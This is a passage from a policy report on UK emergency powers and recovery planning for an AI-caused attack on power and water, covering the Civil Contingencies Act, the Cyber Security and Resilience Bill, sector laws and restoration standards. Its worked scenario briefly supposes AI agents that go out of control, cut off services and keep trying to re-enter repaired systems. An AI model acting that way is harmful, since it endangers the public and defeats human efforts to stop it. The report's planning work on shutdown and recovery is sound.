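In most emergencies ministers get what they need by asking. An electricity distributor that has lost control of its switches will accept almost any help, and few companies would refuse a request from COBR during a blackout. Legal powers still matter because some companies will refuse, and others will want to help but fear the consequences. In the worked scenario, the manager of a UK data centre might be willing to disconnect the machines running the attack, but would want a written order first in case the customer sued or the machines held a hospital's records.

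No Act of Parliament gives ministers an emergency power written for AI. If a company refused a minister's request, ministers would have to rely on a general emergency law that no government has ever used, or on older laws written for particular industries. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add powers to order a named organisation to do something or stop doing it (known as powers of direction), but these are not yet in force.

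### Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act

The broadest power is in Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. It lets ministers make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament has voted on them.

An emergency under Part 2 is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions. War or terrorism also counts if it threatens serious damage to the UK's security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, injuries, and disruption to health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The definition depends almost entirely on the harm rather than the cause, and the event may happen outside the UK. AI agents that cut off power and water would therefore fall within it whether or not a foreign government had launched them, even if they were running on computers abroad.

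The King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, the prime minister, a secretary of state or the Treasury commissioners can make them instead. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, is not among them. The Cabinet Office now houses AISI, but its minister might need a colleague to sign emergency regulations about an AI model.

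Whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, that new legal provision is necessary to deal with some aspect of it, and that the need is urgent. The regulations must also be appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights law.

Whether emergency regulations are necessary depends largely on what other laws already allow. Ministers can use Part 2 to do something that an existing law may cover if relying on that law would risk serious delay, if it might not be effective enough, or if it would take too long to find out whether it applies. This last ground could be very useful in an AI-caused emergency. For example, if government lawyers could not tell in time whether an old statute lets ministers close part of a data centre, ministers could cite that uncertainty as a reason to make emergency regulations.

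The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could. They can ban specified activities, change other laws, and allow officials to requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation. They can also let a minister give orders, including spoken ones. For variant (b), regulations of a page or two might be enough. They could let the energy secretary order any data centre operator in the affected regions, even by telephone, to hand over a customer's records, cut the customer off or power down its machines. They could also let the police enter the site if the operator refused.

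Emergency regulations cannot conscript people, ban strikes, change criminal procedure, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. They can create offences only for disobeying the regulations or orders made under them, or for obstructing people carrying them out. The maximum penalty is three months in prison and a "level 5" fine, which is £5,000 in Scotland and unlimited in England and Wales. A £5,000 fine would do little to deter a cloud company, so the power to enter its building would matter more.

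Regulations lapse at the end of the seventh day, counting the day a minister lays them before Parliament, unless both Houses have approved them by then. Approved regulations expire at the end of the 30th day, counting the day the minister made them. Ministers can then make new regulations, but need Parliament's approval again. The two Houses can also amend or cancel regulations at any point, and if either House is on a long break, it must return within five days.

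Using Part 2 would add coordinators to a chain of command in which it was already unclear who was leading. The regulations must specify the regions they apply to, and a minister must appoint a coordinator for each region, or for Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland if they are affected. Ministers must also consult the devolved governments unless the matter is urgent.

### Why no government has used it

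The government has not used emergency regulations in any emergency since 2004, including Storm Arwen, which cut off power to about a million homes in November 2021. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for views on the Act, explains that governments usually prefer laws written for a particular sector, such as energy or water, because Parliament has already examined whether those powers are proportionate and the people who have to use or obey them know what they contain. The Cabinet Office regards emergency regulations as a last resort and tells planners not to assume they will be available.

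Preferring a sector's own legislation to general emergency law is sensible for a power cut caused by a storm, since there are laws about electricity. It works less well for AI, which has no equivalent law. Officials planning for an AI emergency are therefore the least able to rely on sector legislation, yet they are also instructed not to plan around the general law.

Covid-19 was the most obvious occasion for using Part 2, but ministers chose other laws. They imposed lockdowns in England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and took the new Coronavirus Act through Parliament in six days. BASW's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a guide for social workers, notes that the temporary changes to adult social care and the protection of children in care also used other legislation.

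Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that the government had known about Covid-19 for long enough that a court might not accept it as an emergency under the Act. Parliament was also sitting and could pass a new law. Critics were unconvinced. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, argued that ministers had chosen the public health law partly because it gave Parliament less control. MPs did not vote on the first lockdown regulations until 4 May, 39 days after they took effect. Part 2 would have required both Houses to approve the regulations within a week of receiving them.

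Rees-Mogg's argument would be weaker in the worked scenario, because nobody could have known on Sunday which companies the agents would attack on Monday. A challenger might still argue that the government had known for years that such an attack was possible and had chosen not to legislate. That challenge would probably fail, because the Act does not require an emergency to be a surprise, but government lawyers might still hesitate over it.

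The pandemic also showed how long it takes to write the law. The prime minister told people to stay at home on the evening of 23 March 2020, and the regulations that made this compulsory in England took effect about 64 hours later, at 1pm on 26 March. In the worked scenario, the same delay starting at 09:00 on Monday would last until early Thursday. Most people stayed at home before the regulations took effect, but a company with contracts to honour might well wait until it was legally required to act.

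Officials could produce the Coronavirus Act quickly because they had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. The 1984 Act had been less carefully prepared for the way ministers used it, and a businessman, Simon Dolan, argued in court that it did not permit a national lockdown. The Court of Appeal rejected his case in December 2020, more than eight months after the lockdown began. If an AI-caused emergency lasted two days, ministers relying on a broad reading of an old law would have to act long before a court could rule on whether the law allowed it.

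### Directions under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Part 4 of the Bill would let ministers give orders without first making new law. Under clause 43, a secretary of state could direct a company that the Bill regulates, such as an electricity distributor, a large data centre or an IT contractor. The minister would have to consider that a compromise of the company's systems, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security, and that the direction was necessary and proportionate. GCHQ would advise. Ministers could give a direction whoever was causing the threat, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026), so they would not first have to establish whether it came from Russia, a gang or a runaway AI agent.

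The penalties are much heavier than those under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act. Under the Bill as introduced in November 2025, a company that disobeyed a direction could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

In February 2026 the government resisted adding food suppliers and other businesses to the Bill, saying that regulation should focus on services for which people have little or no alternative, such as electricity, water and the NHS (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026)). But in August the cyber security minister, Baroness Lloyd, proposed amendments that would also let ministers direct companies outside the regulated sectors if a minister considers their activities essential to the economy or daily life, or if such activities depend on their goods or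 services.

A supermarket chain would probably fit that description. An AI developer might too, if hospitals or electricity companies depended on its models. In variant (a), whether ministers could direct the developer might therefore depend on how many essential services used its model for ordinary work, not on how much damage the attackers were doing with it.

Ministers would first have to name the company, or its type of business, in regulations approved by both Houses. In an urgent case, the regulations could take effect at once and last 28 days without a vote, not counting any break of more than four days by either House. This gives Parliament much less control than the seven-day limit in the Civil Contingencies Act.

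Ministers' powers in variant (b) are also uncertain. The Bill would regulate the data centre even if a foreign company ran it, as long as it provided its service in the UK, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. But clause 43 concerns risks arising from the directed company's own systems, or systems it relies on. In the worked scenario, the compromised systems belong to the distributors and the water company, while the data centre is working normally and renting computers to the attacker. The August amendments define a compromise as including "exploitation" of a system, which might cover an attacker who rented the machines with a stolen card, but seems less likely to cover a legitimate customer whose own agent had gone out of control. Parliament could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that allows ministers to direct a company whose systems a person or an AI agent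 is using to attack others.

Lloyd also proposed "vendor-related directions", which would let ministers order an essential-service operator to stop using a supplier's products or to disable those already installed. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, explains that these directions adapt the powers ministers used to restrict Huawei's equipment in 5G networks, but with fewer transparency requirements. The supplier could be anywhere in the world, because the order would go to its British customer. If a distributor's own AI agent were opening switches, a vendor-related direction would be the right tool, because a minister could order every distributor using that product to turn it off. The direction would not stop an attacker from using the same developer's model.

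A related proposal would let ministers require companies to get approval for some technology contracts before signing them. Lord Holmes described the whole package as a parallel regime for high-risk suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. These checks might keep a dangerous product out of a control room, but they are too slow to help once an attack has started.

MPs have questioned how Parliament would scrutinise secret directions. On 10 February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether someone in Parliament would be able to examine directions that ministers had redacted, and the minister said yes. Nine days later the government gave a weaker assurance in a letter, which said that ministers would normally lay directions before Parliament but "could" use alternatives, such as private reading rooms or briefings for individual shadow ministers, where national security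 prevented this. In a committee debate reproduced by TheyWorkForYou, Spencer objected that "could" was different from "will".

For vendor-related directions, ministers would publish a notice and report the number of directions to Parliament each year. The notice would have to name the company receiving the direction, but not the supplier, and ministers could leave out details that would harm national security. They could also forbid the company to discuss the direction. Secrecy may be necessary when a direction would reveal what GCHQ knows. In the worked scenario, however, if the energy secretary secretly ordered one distributor to disconnect its remote controls, the other distributors might need to know why, and so might the council when repairs slowed down.

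### Powers over particular industries

Ministers already have considerable power over the companies under attack. Under the Electricity Act 1989, the energy secretary can direct a licensed electricity company to take, or not take, a particular action to protect its installations or reduce the effects of a civil emergency. The energy secretary must consult the company first, but in an emergency this might take only one phone call. The Water Industry Act 1991 gives ministers a similar power over water companies. The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers control the supply and use of fuel and electricity, and would provide a legal basis for rationing.

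The energy secretary could therefore already order an electricity distributor that had not been attacked to disconnect its remote controls if it refused to do so. Ministers would find it hard to know whether to give that order, because disconnecting a healthy network slows repairs. These laws do not cover the company that runs the AI model or the building that houses it.

The Communications Act 2003 comes closer. It lets ministers direct Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or communications service if public safety or national security requires it. In variant (b), they might use this power against the networks that connect the data centre to the internet. Nobody has tested it for this purpose, and using it could also disconnect every other customer at the site.

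Telecoms law also contains the restrictions on Huawei that the Bill would adapt. The government announced in July 2020 that operators would have to remove the company's equipment from 5G networks. Parliament passed the necessary law in November 2021, ministers sent legal directions to 35 operators in October 2022, and the deadline for removal is the end of 2027. The government chose a slow timetable to avoid disrupting mobile services. The case therefore shows that ministers can make large companies replace a supplier, but it is weak evidence of how fast they could act in an emergency.

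Foreign investment law is of limited use here because its powers depend on an acquisition. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 allows ministers to block, undo or attach conditions to takeovers that threaten national security, and buyers must notify the government of many deals involving AI, energy or data infrastructure. Ministers can impose an interim order while they investigate, and companies that disobey can face heavy fines. If a hostile owner had recently acquired the data centre in variant (b), ministers might be able to restrict how the owner ran the site, but they could not do so if the attacker had only rented servers there.

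Two laws on surveillance and intelligence give ministers further options. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a secretary of state can, with a senior judge's approval, require a telecommunications operator in the UK to take particular steps for national security, including to deal with a civil emergency. The Act defines such operators broadly, but it is unclear whether the definition covers AI developers or companies that rent out space for servers. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a secretary of state can authorise GCHQ to interfere with computers in Britain or abroad. GCHQ would not need a company's cooperation, and could act against a single machine without closing a building. The authorisation protects British officials under British law, but not under foreign law if the machine is abroad.

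### The worked scenario, power by power

The table compares what each power would allow in the three variants. The last three powers depend on the Bill and the regulations made under it. The entries assume that officials have identified the developer or the data centre, which they may not have done by 09:00.

| Power | (a) US developer's servers | (b) UK data centre | (c) Open-weight copies | How soon | Could ministers enforce it? |
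|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Information, restriction and shutdown, though its force abroad is doubtful | Information, restriction and shutdown | The same as (b), for machines found in the UK | Hours if officials have a draft ready, probably days if not | Yes in the UK, through police and courts |
| Electricity and water directions | Orders to the victims only | Orders to the victims only | Orders to the victims only | Hours | Yes, against licensed companies |
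| Communications Act | Restriction of UK networks, but not of the developer | Restriction of the site's connections | Restriction of connections to machines found in the UK | Possibly the same day | Probably, but untested |
| National Security and Investment Act | None without a relevant takeover | None without a relevant takeover | None | Weeks or months, though interim orders are quicker | Yes in the UK |
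| Intelligence and investigatory powers | Information, if the developer falls within an agreement with the US | Information, and interference with particular machines | Interference with any machine that GCHQ can find | Hours for an urgent warrant, longer for records held abroad | Interference needs no cooperation |
| Bill: national security directions | Restriction, if ministers have listed the developer as essential | Possibly all three, if the site's systems count as compromised | Orders to the victims only | Hours for a regulated company | Large fines, but hard to collect abroad |
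| Bill: vendor-related directions | Could stop the victims using the developer's products | Could stop the victims using the site | Could stop the victims using the model | Hours for a simple ban | Yes, against the British customer |
| Bill: October amendment on AI | Information and testing | Information and testing of the developer | Information from the original developer, if there is one | Only after further regulations | Uncertain abroad |

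Outside Part 2, no law clearly lets ministers order an AI developer to restrict a model, or a data centre to switch off one customer's machines. The government seems to have accepted this, because Howse reported that by September 2026 ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. But they opposed an amendment that would have created last-resort powers to shut down AI systems and data centres.

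In variant (b), ministers have a power to shut down a data centre under Part 2, so the claim that they have none is too strong. That power would let them do nearly everything a purpose-built law would. But the order could easily come too late, because officials would have to draft the regulations, a minister would have to be satisfied that every condition was met, and someone would have to explain the regulations to a data centre manager who had never heard of them. If the government had a draft ready and had shown it to the industry, this might take two or three hours.

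A quick order would not help if ministers had misread the law. During an attack, officials could also lose hours arguing over whether a rented server counts as "exploited" under clause 43, or whether the Communications Act allows Ofcom to isolate a data centre. An exercise with government lawyers would identify such questions beforehand, and the government could then ask Parliament to clarify the wording. The lawyers should also decide in advance which power they would try first, because a company that received orders under three different Acts might not know which one to obey.

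In variant (a), ministers' limited reach abroad would matter more than gaps in British law. Emergency regulations must specify which parts of the UK they apply to, so they probably could not bind a company for what it does in California. Parliament can pass laws about conduct overseas, and the Bill expressly covers some foreign suppliers, but ministers cannot send British police to enforce an order at a data centre in the United States.

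Ministers would have some leverage because several large developers have staff and offices in London and might be liable to fines in the UK. Smith reports that ministers could impose sanctions on developers that did not comply with inspections under the October amendment. The harshest sanction would be to block the developer's service in the UK. This would not stop attackers who connected from another country, and it would take the model away from British hospitals and from the security teams trying to repair the damage. A threat to block a model would also be hard to believe because, as Smith points out, Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own and so depends on American and Chinese models.

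Information is easier to get from the United States. An agreement that took effect in 2022 lets British investigators seek data directly from American companies in serious criminal cases. But they cannot use it to target Americans or people in the United States, so it may fail if the attackers' accounts belong to Americans. An order for data would also leave the agents running. They would be stopped fastest if the developer acted voluntarily or the American government ordered it to act.

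In variant (c), once officials had found a machine, ministers could lawfully have it seized under emergency regulations if it was in Britain, or authorise GCHQ to disable it if it was abroad. But the copies of the model are on scattered machines, many probably belonging to people who do not know that their computers are involved. If ministers ordered everyone to delete the model, law-abiding users would comply, but the attackers' copies would keep running. Powers over the victims would be more useful, because ministers could at least make the distributors and the water company disconnect the systems that the agents were trying to enter.

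### The 2026 review of the Act

The government could address some of these problems in its review of the Civil Contingencies Act, due in 2027. Every five years it must review the planning regulations made under the Act, and it has chosen to review the Act itself as well. The Cabinet Office collected views between 14 July and 4 October 2026 and promised to respond by 27 December or explain any delay.

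Part of the review covers whether the conditions for using Part 2, which the Cabinet Office calls the "triple lock", are still appropriate. It follows a recommendation from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government consider using Part 2 as a temporary framework in the first stage of a serious emergency, until Parliament can pass a more specific law with its own safeguards. The inquiry was thinking mainly of pandemics, but the same arrangement would suit an AI-caused emergency even better, because there is no older AI law to use instead.

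None of the questions about Part 2 mentions AI, although respondents could raise it in a general answer of up to 250 words. Other questions cover whether local resilience forums should have statutory status, whether more infrastructure companies should have duties under the Act, and whether the Act should apply to central government's own arrangements. Central government currently has no statutory planning duty like the one the Act places on councils and the emergency services.

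Loosening the triple lock would do little to help ministers respond to an AI emergency. The conditions already allow them to act before an emergency begins and when they are unsure whether another law applies, and the worked scenario would probably meet all of the conditions by mid-morning. The conditions also protect the public from a minister who might use emergency powers for convenience. That protection matters more when the powers include shutting down computers that people and businesses use every day.

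The most useful improvement would be for officials to draft emergency regulations for data centres and AI services now, publish them for criticism and rehearse them with the companies concerned. This would not need new legislation, whereas changing the Act would. The Cabinet Office advises planners not to assume that emergency powers will be available. That is sound advice for a council deciding how many generators to buy, but it would be a poor reason for central government to put off drafting the regulations until an emergency happens.

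## Keeping essential services running and restoring them

Engineers have to reconnect 400,000 homes and keep clean water flowing whatever orders ministers give. Much of this work would be the same after a storm, so money spent preparing for it is useful even if AI never causes an emergency.

The closest precedent for the worked scenario is the attack on Ukraine's electricity grid on 23 December 2015. Attackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors and opened switches at dozens of substations, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. But the attackers had also wrecked the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so staff had to operate some substations by hand for months. A British distributor should likewise expect to restore power long before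 it can trust its control systems again.

### From isolation to reconnection

An operator under attack starts by isolating the affected systems. In the worked scenario, the distributors would cut their control networks off from their offices, the internet and any contractors with remote access. They would probably disconnect more systems than the agents had reached, because they would not yet know how far the agents had spread. When attackers got into Jaguar Land Rover's systems at the end of August 2025, the carmaker shut down its network to contain them, and its factories stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that grades British cyber incidents, put the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers.

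A carmaker can stop production for five weeks without endangering anyone, but a water company or an electricity distributor has to keep operating manually. If each large substation supplies about 8,000 homes, engineers would have to visit 50 substations to reconnect everybody in the worked scenario. Three distributors could probably do this in a day. Running the network this way for weeks would be harder, because somebody would have to drive back to a substation every time a fault occurred.

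While the service is running below its normal level, someone has to ration it. Britain's best-known plan for this is the Electricity Supply Emergency Code, under which distributors cut off power to areas in turn during a long shortage. The UK government (2026) says it will not use the code for sudden shortfalls, which NESO (the National Energy System Operator) and the distributors handle themselves. The worked scenario involves a shortage of generators, diesel, tankers and engineers rather than electricity, and the best use of them may not be obvious. For example, a spare generator might do more good at a pumping station than at a hospital dialysis unit if the station supplies water to both the unit and 20,000 homes.

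Meanwhile, specialists rebuild the computers from backups of software, settings and data made before the intruders got in. Usable backups can be hard to find. If the intruders got in three months ago, last week's backup may contain their software, and a four-month-old backup lacks every change since, such as the settings for a new solar farm.

The pathology company Synnovis took months to recover fully from the 2024 outage that led hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. In the meantime, hospitals could not match patients' blood as quickly as usual. They used more type O, which is safe for most people, and the NHS had to appeal for donors. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS trust disclosed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. The hospitals stayed open throughout, so counting only closed services would miss much of the harm.

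Finally, the operator reconnects its systems a few at a time, checking each group for signs of the attacker before adding the next. Managers will be under pressure to hurry, because every day of manual operation costs money and exhausts staff.

### How AI makes recovery harder

An attacker who is still active can undo the repairs. A rebuilt computer has the same flaws as the old one unless someone has found and fixed them, and AI agents can keep looking for others at little expense. Suppose the four companies have 20 important systems between them, and specialists are 95% sure that each one is clean. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are clean is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so an agent is probably still in at least one of them when the companies reconnect. The safest course is to leave the remote controls off until the attack has stopped everywhere, but in variant (c)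 of the scenario, where open-weight copies run on scattered machines, nobody may know when that is.

Recovery also needs specialists whom other victims will need at the same time. Many companies pay a security firm in advance for help after an attack, but one firm may have dozens of such clients and be relying on them not all needing help at once. Control equipment makers have few engineers who know their older products. Operators that have not been attacked may ask for the same specialists to check their networks, and it would be hard to tell them to wait.

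A newer problem is that a service may have come to depend on the AI system that needs to be switched off. Suppose a water company has let an AI model schedule its pumps for five years, and the developer suspends the model for all customers because attackers are using it. The pumps still work, but the people who used to schedule them have retired.

NESO is building a software tool to help its control engineers choose how to restart the grid, and its plans are an example of how to limit dependence on such tools. It rated a delay to the tool as likely but gave it the lowest possible score for impact, because engineers could still do the work manually. But NESO expects the tool's role to grow, so a delay or failure in 2030 might matter more. Operators could check their dependence on AI by switching each system off for a day every few months and seeing what staff struggle to do.

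### Restoring electricity after a total shutdown

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so if the whole national grid lost power, engineers would have to restore it in stages. A few stations have contracts to start without grid power. Each would supply a small area around it, known as a power island, and distributors would add customers in blocks as more generators joined. Engineers would then connect the islands. If a block used more electricity than expected, the island might collapse and engineers would have to begin again.

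In 2021 the government set a legal standard for restoring electricity supply. According to NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard*, the system operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand in Great Britain within five days. It has until 31 December 2026 to meet the standard.

NESO expects to meet the deadline. The main evidence is its *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft from early 2026. Generators with 83% of the capacity under NESO agreements (60 of 72 gigawatts) had confirmed that by the deadline they would be able to withstand 72 hours without outside power. Generators with 78% of the capacity expected to complete every required check, including testing their phones and confirming their cyber security. NESO considered this enough to meet the targets.

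The standard requires the capability to restore power, but nobody can black out the country to test it, so NESO relies on tests of individual power stations, exercises and a computer model. The model assumes that distributors reconnect the first block of customers two and a half hours after NESO confirms the shutdown, and then another every ten minutes on average. At that rate, a single local plan could reconnect about 130 blocks in the first 24 hours. Ten minutes is faster than some distributors have managed before, though all of them told NESO they were confident of achieving it. In its list of risks, NESO gave the highest combined score for likelihood and impact to the possibility that its modelling assumptions were unrealistic.

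Some of the rules will also be late. NESO's *GC0186* (2026), a consultation on changes to the grid's technical code, covers how fast network companies must switch and how regional restoration plans should work. The regulator will not receive the final proposals until late spring 2027. NESO said it would be ideal, "though not critical", for the changes to be in force by the deadline, and it can ask companies to follow the plans voluntarily in the meantime.

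The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 suggests that the targets are achievable in good conditions. The collapse took about 27 seconds from the first big loss of generation, according to Lyon's *A User's Guide to Blackouts*. Spain's grid operator had the transmission network running again in roughly 16 hours, and Portugal's operator was faster. Conditions were good because it was spring, Spain could draw power from France and Morocco, and the control systems were undamaged. Only undersea cables connect Great Britain to its neighbours, and the older ones need a live network at both ends to work.

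Other estimates for Britain are less optimistic. *Three Days' Supplies?*, a post by the blogger tjthorne1, reports that in the 2026 risk register's scenario for a national outage, restoring 60% of demand takes two days and reconnecting everyone takes five or six. The register describes a reasonable worst case, so its slower timings don't contradict the legal standard. The post also reports an October 2026 paper by Paul Burgess, a retired engineer, who thought full restoration could take ten days or longer in bad winter conditions, partly because batteries and hydroelectric stores might already be empty when the grid failed.

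A cyber attack could make the model wrong in a way that cold weather would not, because NESO assumes that the remote control systems will work for at least 72 hours after the power fails. This is sensible as an assumption about backup batteries, but AI agents might have disabled the controls before the blackout began. If engineers had to switch by hand and took 30 minutes over each block, a plan that should reconnect 130 blocks in 24 hours would reconnect only 44. The true effect would be more complicated, since blocks get larger as restoration proceeds, but the 60% target would be in serious doubt. NESO has probably done enough to meet the standard after an accident, but it has not shown publicly that it could do so after an attack on the controls.

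The standard would not apply to the worked scenario, because the national grid is still live and only the distributors' networks have failed. Distributors must compensate customers left without power for too long, but have no equivalent duty to restore 60% of supply within a day. After Storm Arwen in 2021, almost 4,000 homes were without power for more than a week.

### Emergency water

If the mains supply fails, an English or Welsh water company must provide at least 10 litres of drinking water per person per day. In *Alternative water supplies*, Anglian Water promises this within 24 hours, and 20 litres a day if the problem lasts longer than 120 hours. According to the UK government's *Water supply interruptions or outages*, a person needs 2.5 to 3 litres a day to survive, and 10 litres also covers basic cooking and hygiene. Ten litres would flush a toilet no more than once or twice.

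South East Water apparently failed to meet this requirement in Tunbridge Wells after a treatment works broke down in late November 2025 and up to 60,170 people lost their supply. The cause was poor control and maintenance, not a cyber attack. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Security and Emergency Measures Event* (2026) concludes that the company's bottled water seemed to fall short of 10 litres per person throughout the first five days. Its figures for tankers were too unreliable to show whether they made up the difference. At the peak, three bottled water stations served more than 60,000 people and were hard to reach without a car. Deliveries to care homes and surgeries were late, and a kidney treatment centre had to close at times.

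South East Water told the inspectors that it had no outage plan for the treatment works. It had already had similar failures in the same area in 2022 and 2023. The regulator Ofwat has since agreed a £30.5 million package of penalties and redress with the company for this and other failures, according to AJ Bell's *South East Water to pay GBP30.5 million after repeated supply failures*.

Other water companies may be much better prepared, but the quantities needed in a larger emergency would test any of them. If the water company in the worked scenario left 500,000 people without water, it would have to distribute 5 million litres a day, or 200 loads of a 25,000-litre tanker. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Guidance on Alternative Supply Operations* (2026) allows companies to borrow equipment from each other in an emergency, but warns them not to rely on this to make up for poor planning.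 Borrowed food tankers need cleaning, disinfecting and a satisfactory laboratory sample before they can carry drinking water.

The inspectorate's guidance also normally requires companies to put "boil before use" signs on the tanks where people collect water, because a dirty bucket could contaminate the water. In a power cut, households that rely on electric kettles and hobs could not follow that instruction. Companies can avoid the problem by handing out sterile containers, which exempts them from the rule for the first fill only, or by sending bottled water to areas without power and tanks to areas that still have it.

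The House of Lords committee on national resilience wants water companies to show that they could maintain emergency supplies in a long outage, according to LBC. That would be an improvement, since inspectors learned only after customers had lost their water supply that South East Water had no outage plan.

### Government systems and Cyber Shield

Government departments would have to recover their own systems too. In January 2025 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that independent reviewers had examined 58 critical government IT systems and found significant gaps in their defences. Departments were also running at least 228 "legacy" systems, which are old and hard to maintain, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. The intrusion at the Department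 for Work and Pensions in November 2026 suggests that these findings, now nearly two years old, still hold.

A year after the auditors' report, ministers published a Government Cyber Action Plan with more than £210 million of funding. The plan is meant to strengthen defences, speed up the response to incidents and make clear who is accountable (Horton, 2026, *UK Government launches £210 million Cyber Action Plan*). It also created the Government Cyber Unit. Technology executives cautiously welcomed the plan but warned that money would achieve little without reforms to how departments are run (Williams, 2026, *UK unveils GBP £210m plan to bolster cyber defences*). In April 2026 ministers announced another £90 million over three years, mainly to help small and medium-sized businesses, Computer Weekly reported.

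The most ambitious project is Cyber Shield, which the NCSC set out in July 2026. According to SecurityWeek, the NCSC wants to build a national system of frontier AI agents that find and reduce cyber risks and defend networks as fast as automated attacks happen. It has asked infrastructure companies, universities and AI developers to help.

Cyber Shield could ease the shortage of specialists. Software agents could search thousands of machines for traces of an intruder while human experts dealt with the hardest cases. But it would also make defenders dependent on frontier models. In variant (a), where the attack runs on a US developer's servers, the developer might suspend a model that both the attackers and the defenders were using. The NCSC could reduce this risk by making sure Cyber Shield can switch between models from different developers, including at least one that runs on computers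 in Britain.

### Households, stockpiles and Nordic practice

On 22 October 2026 the UK government launched Be Ready, a campaign asking households to keep enough supplies to manage for 72 hours without electricity, water or phones. The recommended supplies include tinned food, a torch, essential medicines, a battery or wind-up radio, cash in case card machines fail, and three litres of drinking water per person per day, so a family of four would store 36 litres. Outlook India's *Is Britain Preparing For A Major Crisis?* reports research cited by the government in which only 13% of people felt prepared for such an emergency and 84% wanted more information.

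Ministers say households with supplies would free the emergency services to help those who need them most. If the 13% figure held in the worked scenario, about 350,000 of the 400,000 households without power would not feel ready. If the share that feels ready rose to half, about 150,000 fewer households would be likely to need help on the first day. This would do less for people who depend on medical equipment, cannot afford an extra week's shopping or have nowhere to store it.

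Ruchica S, in *What Is 'Black Sky'*, contrasts the three days of household supplies with the five days NESO would have to restore the whole grid. The two figures are less inconsistent than they look, because many households would have power again after a day or two. Those reconnected last would still run out of supplies, and in rural areas they might be the same people who usually wait longest after storms.

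The Nordic countries ask more of the public, and some of them hold much larger stocks. Sweden sent every household a booklet on crisis and war in late 2024, and both Sweden and Norway advise people to prepare to manage for a week. Finland recommends only 72 hours, but its government keeps reserves of grain and fuel and requires drug companies to hold several months' supply of many medicines. In Parallel Parliament's *Civil Preparedness for War Debate* (2026), Lord Farmer cited evidence from the Nordic ambassadors, who described decades of work on preparedness.

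Britain requires an eight-week buffer stock for certain medicines. The Lords committee doubted whether this covered enough products, and noted that the last British antibiotics factory closed in 2025. The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) reports that the committee also wants the government to send booklets to every home and build an app based on Finland's. The booklet is probably the better idea because an app, though good for getting people to prepare, is a poor way to reach them once the mobile network has failed.

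Food is a weaker point. Nine retailers sell about 95% of the food bought in British supermarkets, and they hold little spare stock. The National Audit Office found in autumn 2026 that the environment department had not done enough in recent years to make food supply chains more resilient, according to Eastern Eye's *UK households urged to stock up on food and water*. Tinned food at home would help a family through a few days of empty shelves, but only retailers and the government can prepare for shortages that last a few weeks.

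### Whether this protects more than powers over AI

A minister with limited time and money could argue that better recovery would protect people more than new powers over AI, because it helps whatever the cause of an outage. As an invented example, suppose a region has five long power cuts in 20 years, one of them caused by AI. If better preparation restored electricity a day sooner each time, it would prevent five days of blackout in total. The authority to shut down an AI system could help in only one of the five power cuts, and would have to shorten it by five days to do as much good. In variant (c), that authority might not help at all.

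The funding is also small compared with the damage from attacks. A Lords committee puts the cost of cyber attacks to the UK at £14.7 billion a year, according to UA.News' *Lords urge Britain to update crisis planning*. The £210 million planned for government systems is about a ninth of the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack alone.

But the calculation assumes that recovery works while the attack continues, which may not be true. Engineers can reconnect a substation by hand in an hour, but they cannot safely return to normal working while agents are still trying to get back in. In variants (a) and (b), where one company could stop the agents, a quick shutdown might cut manual working from two weeks to two days. If AI-caused attacks became common, the example's figure of one power cut in five would be too low, and the case for powers would be stronger.

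Cost does not force the government to choose between a shutdown power and preparing for outages, because passing a law is cheap compared with buying a fleet of tankers. The two compete mainly for ministers' attention and time in Parliament. The stronger argument for putting preparation first is that a shutdown power would be of little use to a town whose water company had no plan for losing its treatment works. The government already has the legal authority to make water companies plan for that. It could start by requiring every large water company and electricity distributor to show that it can run for a week without its remote controls or its AI systems.

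## Emergency powers in the United States, the European Union, Australia and China

The UK and similar states may depend on a foreign government to stop an AI-caused attack, because most leading AI developers are in the United States or China. A water company can still plan to run its pumps by hand, whoever made the model. The main questions about each government's powers are whether AI developers must report incidents, who can order a model restricted, who can intervene at an infrastructure operator, and whether anyone has used these powers.

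### Reporting and voluntary testing in the United States

No federal law requires American AI developers to report incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order made them tell the government about safety tests on their largest models, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

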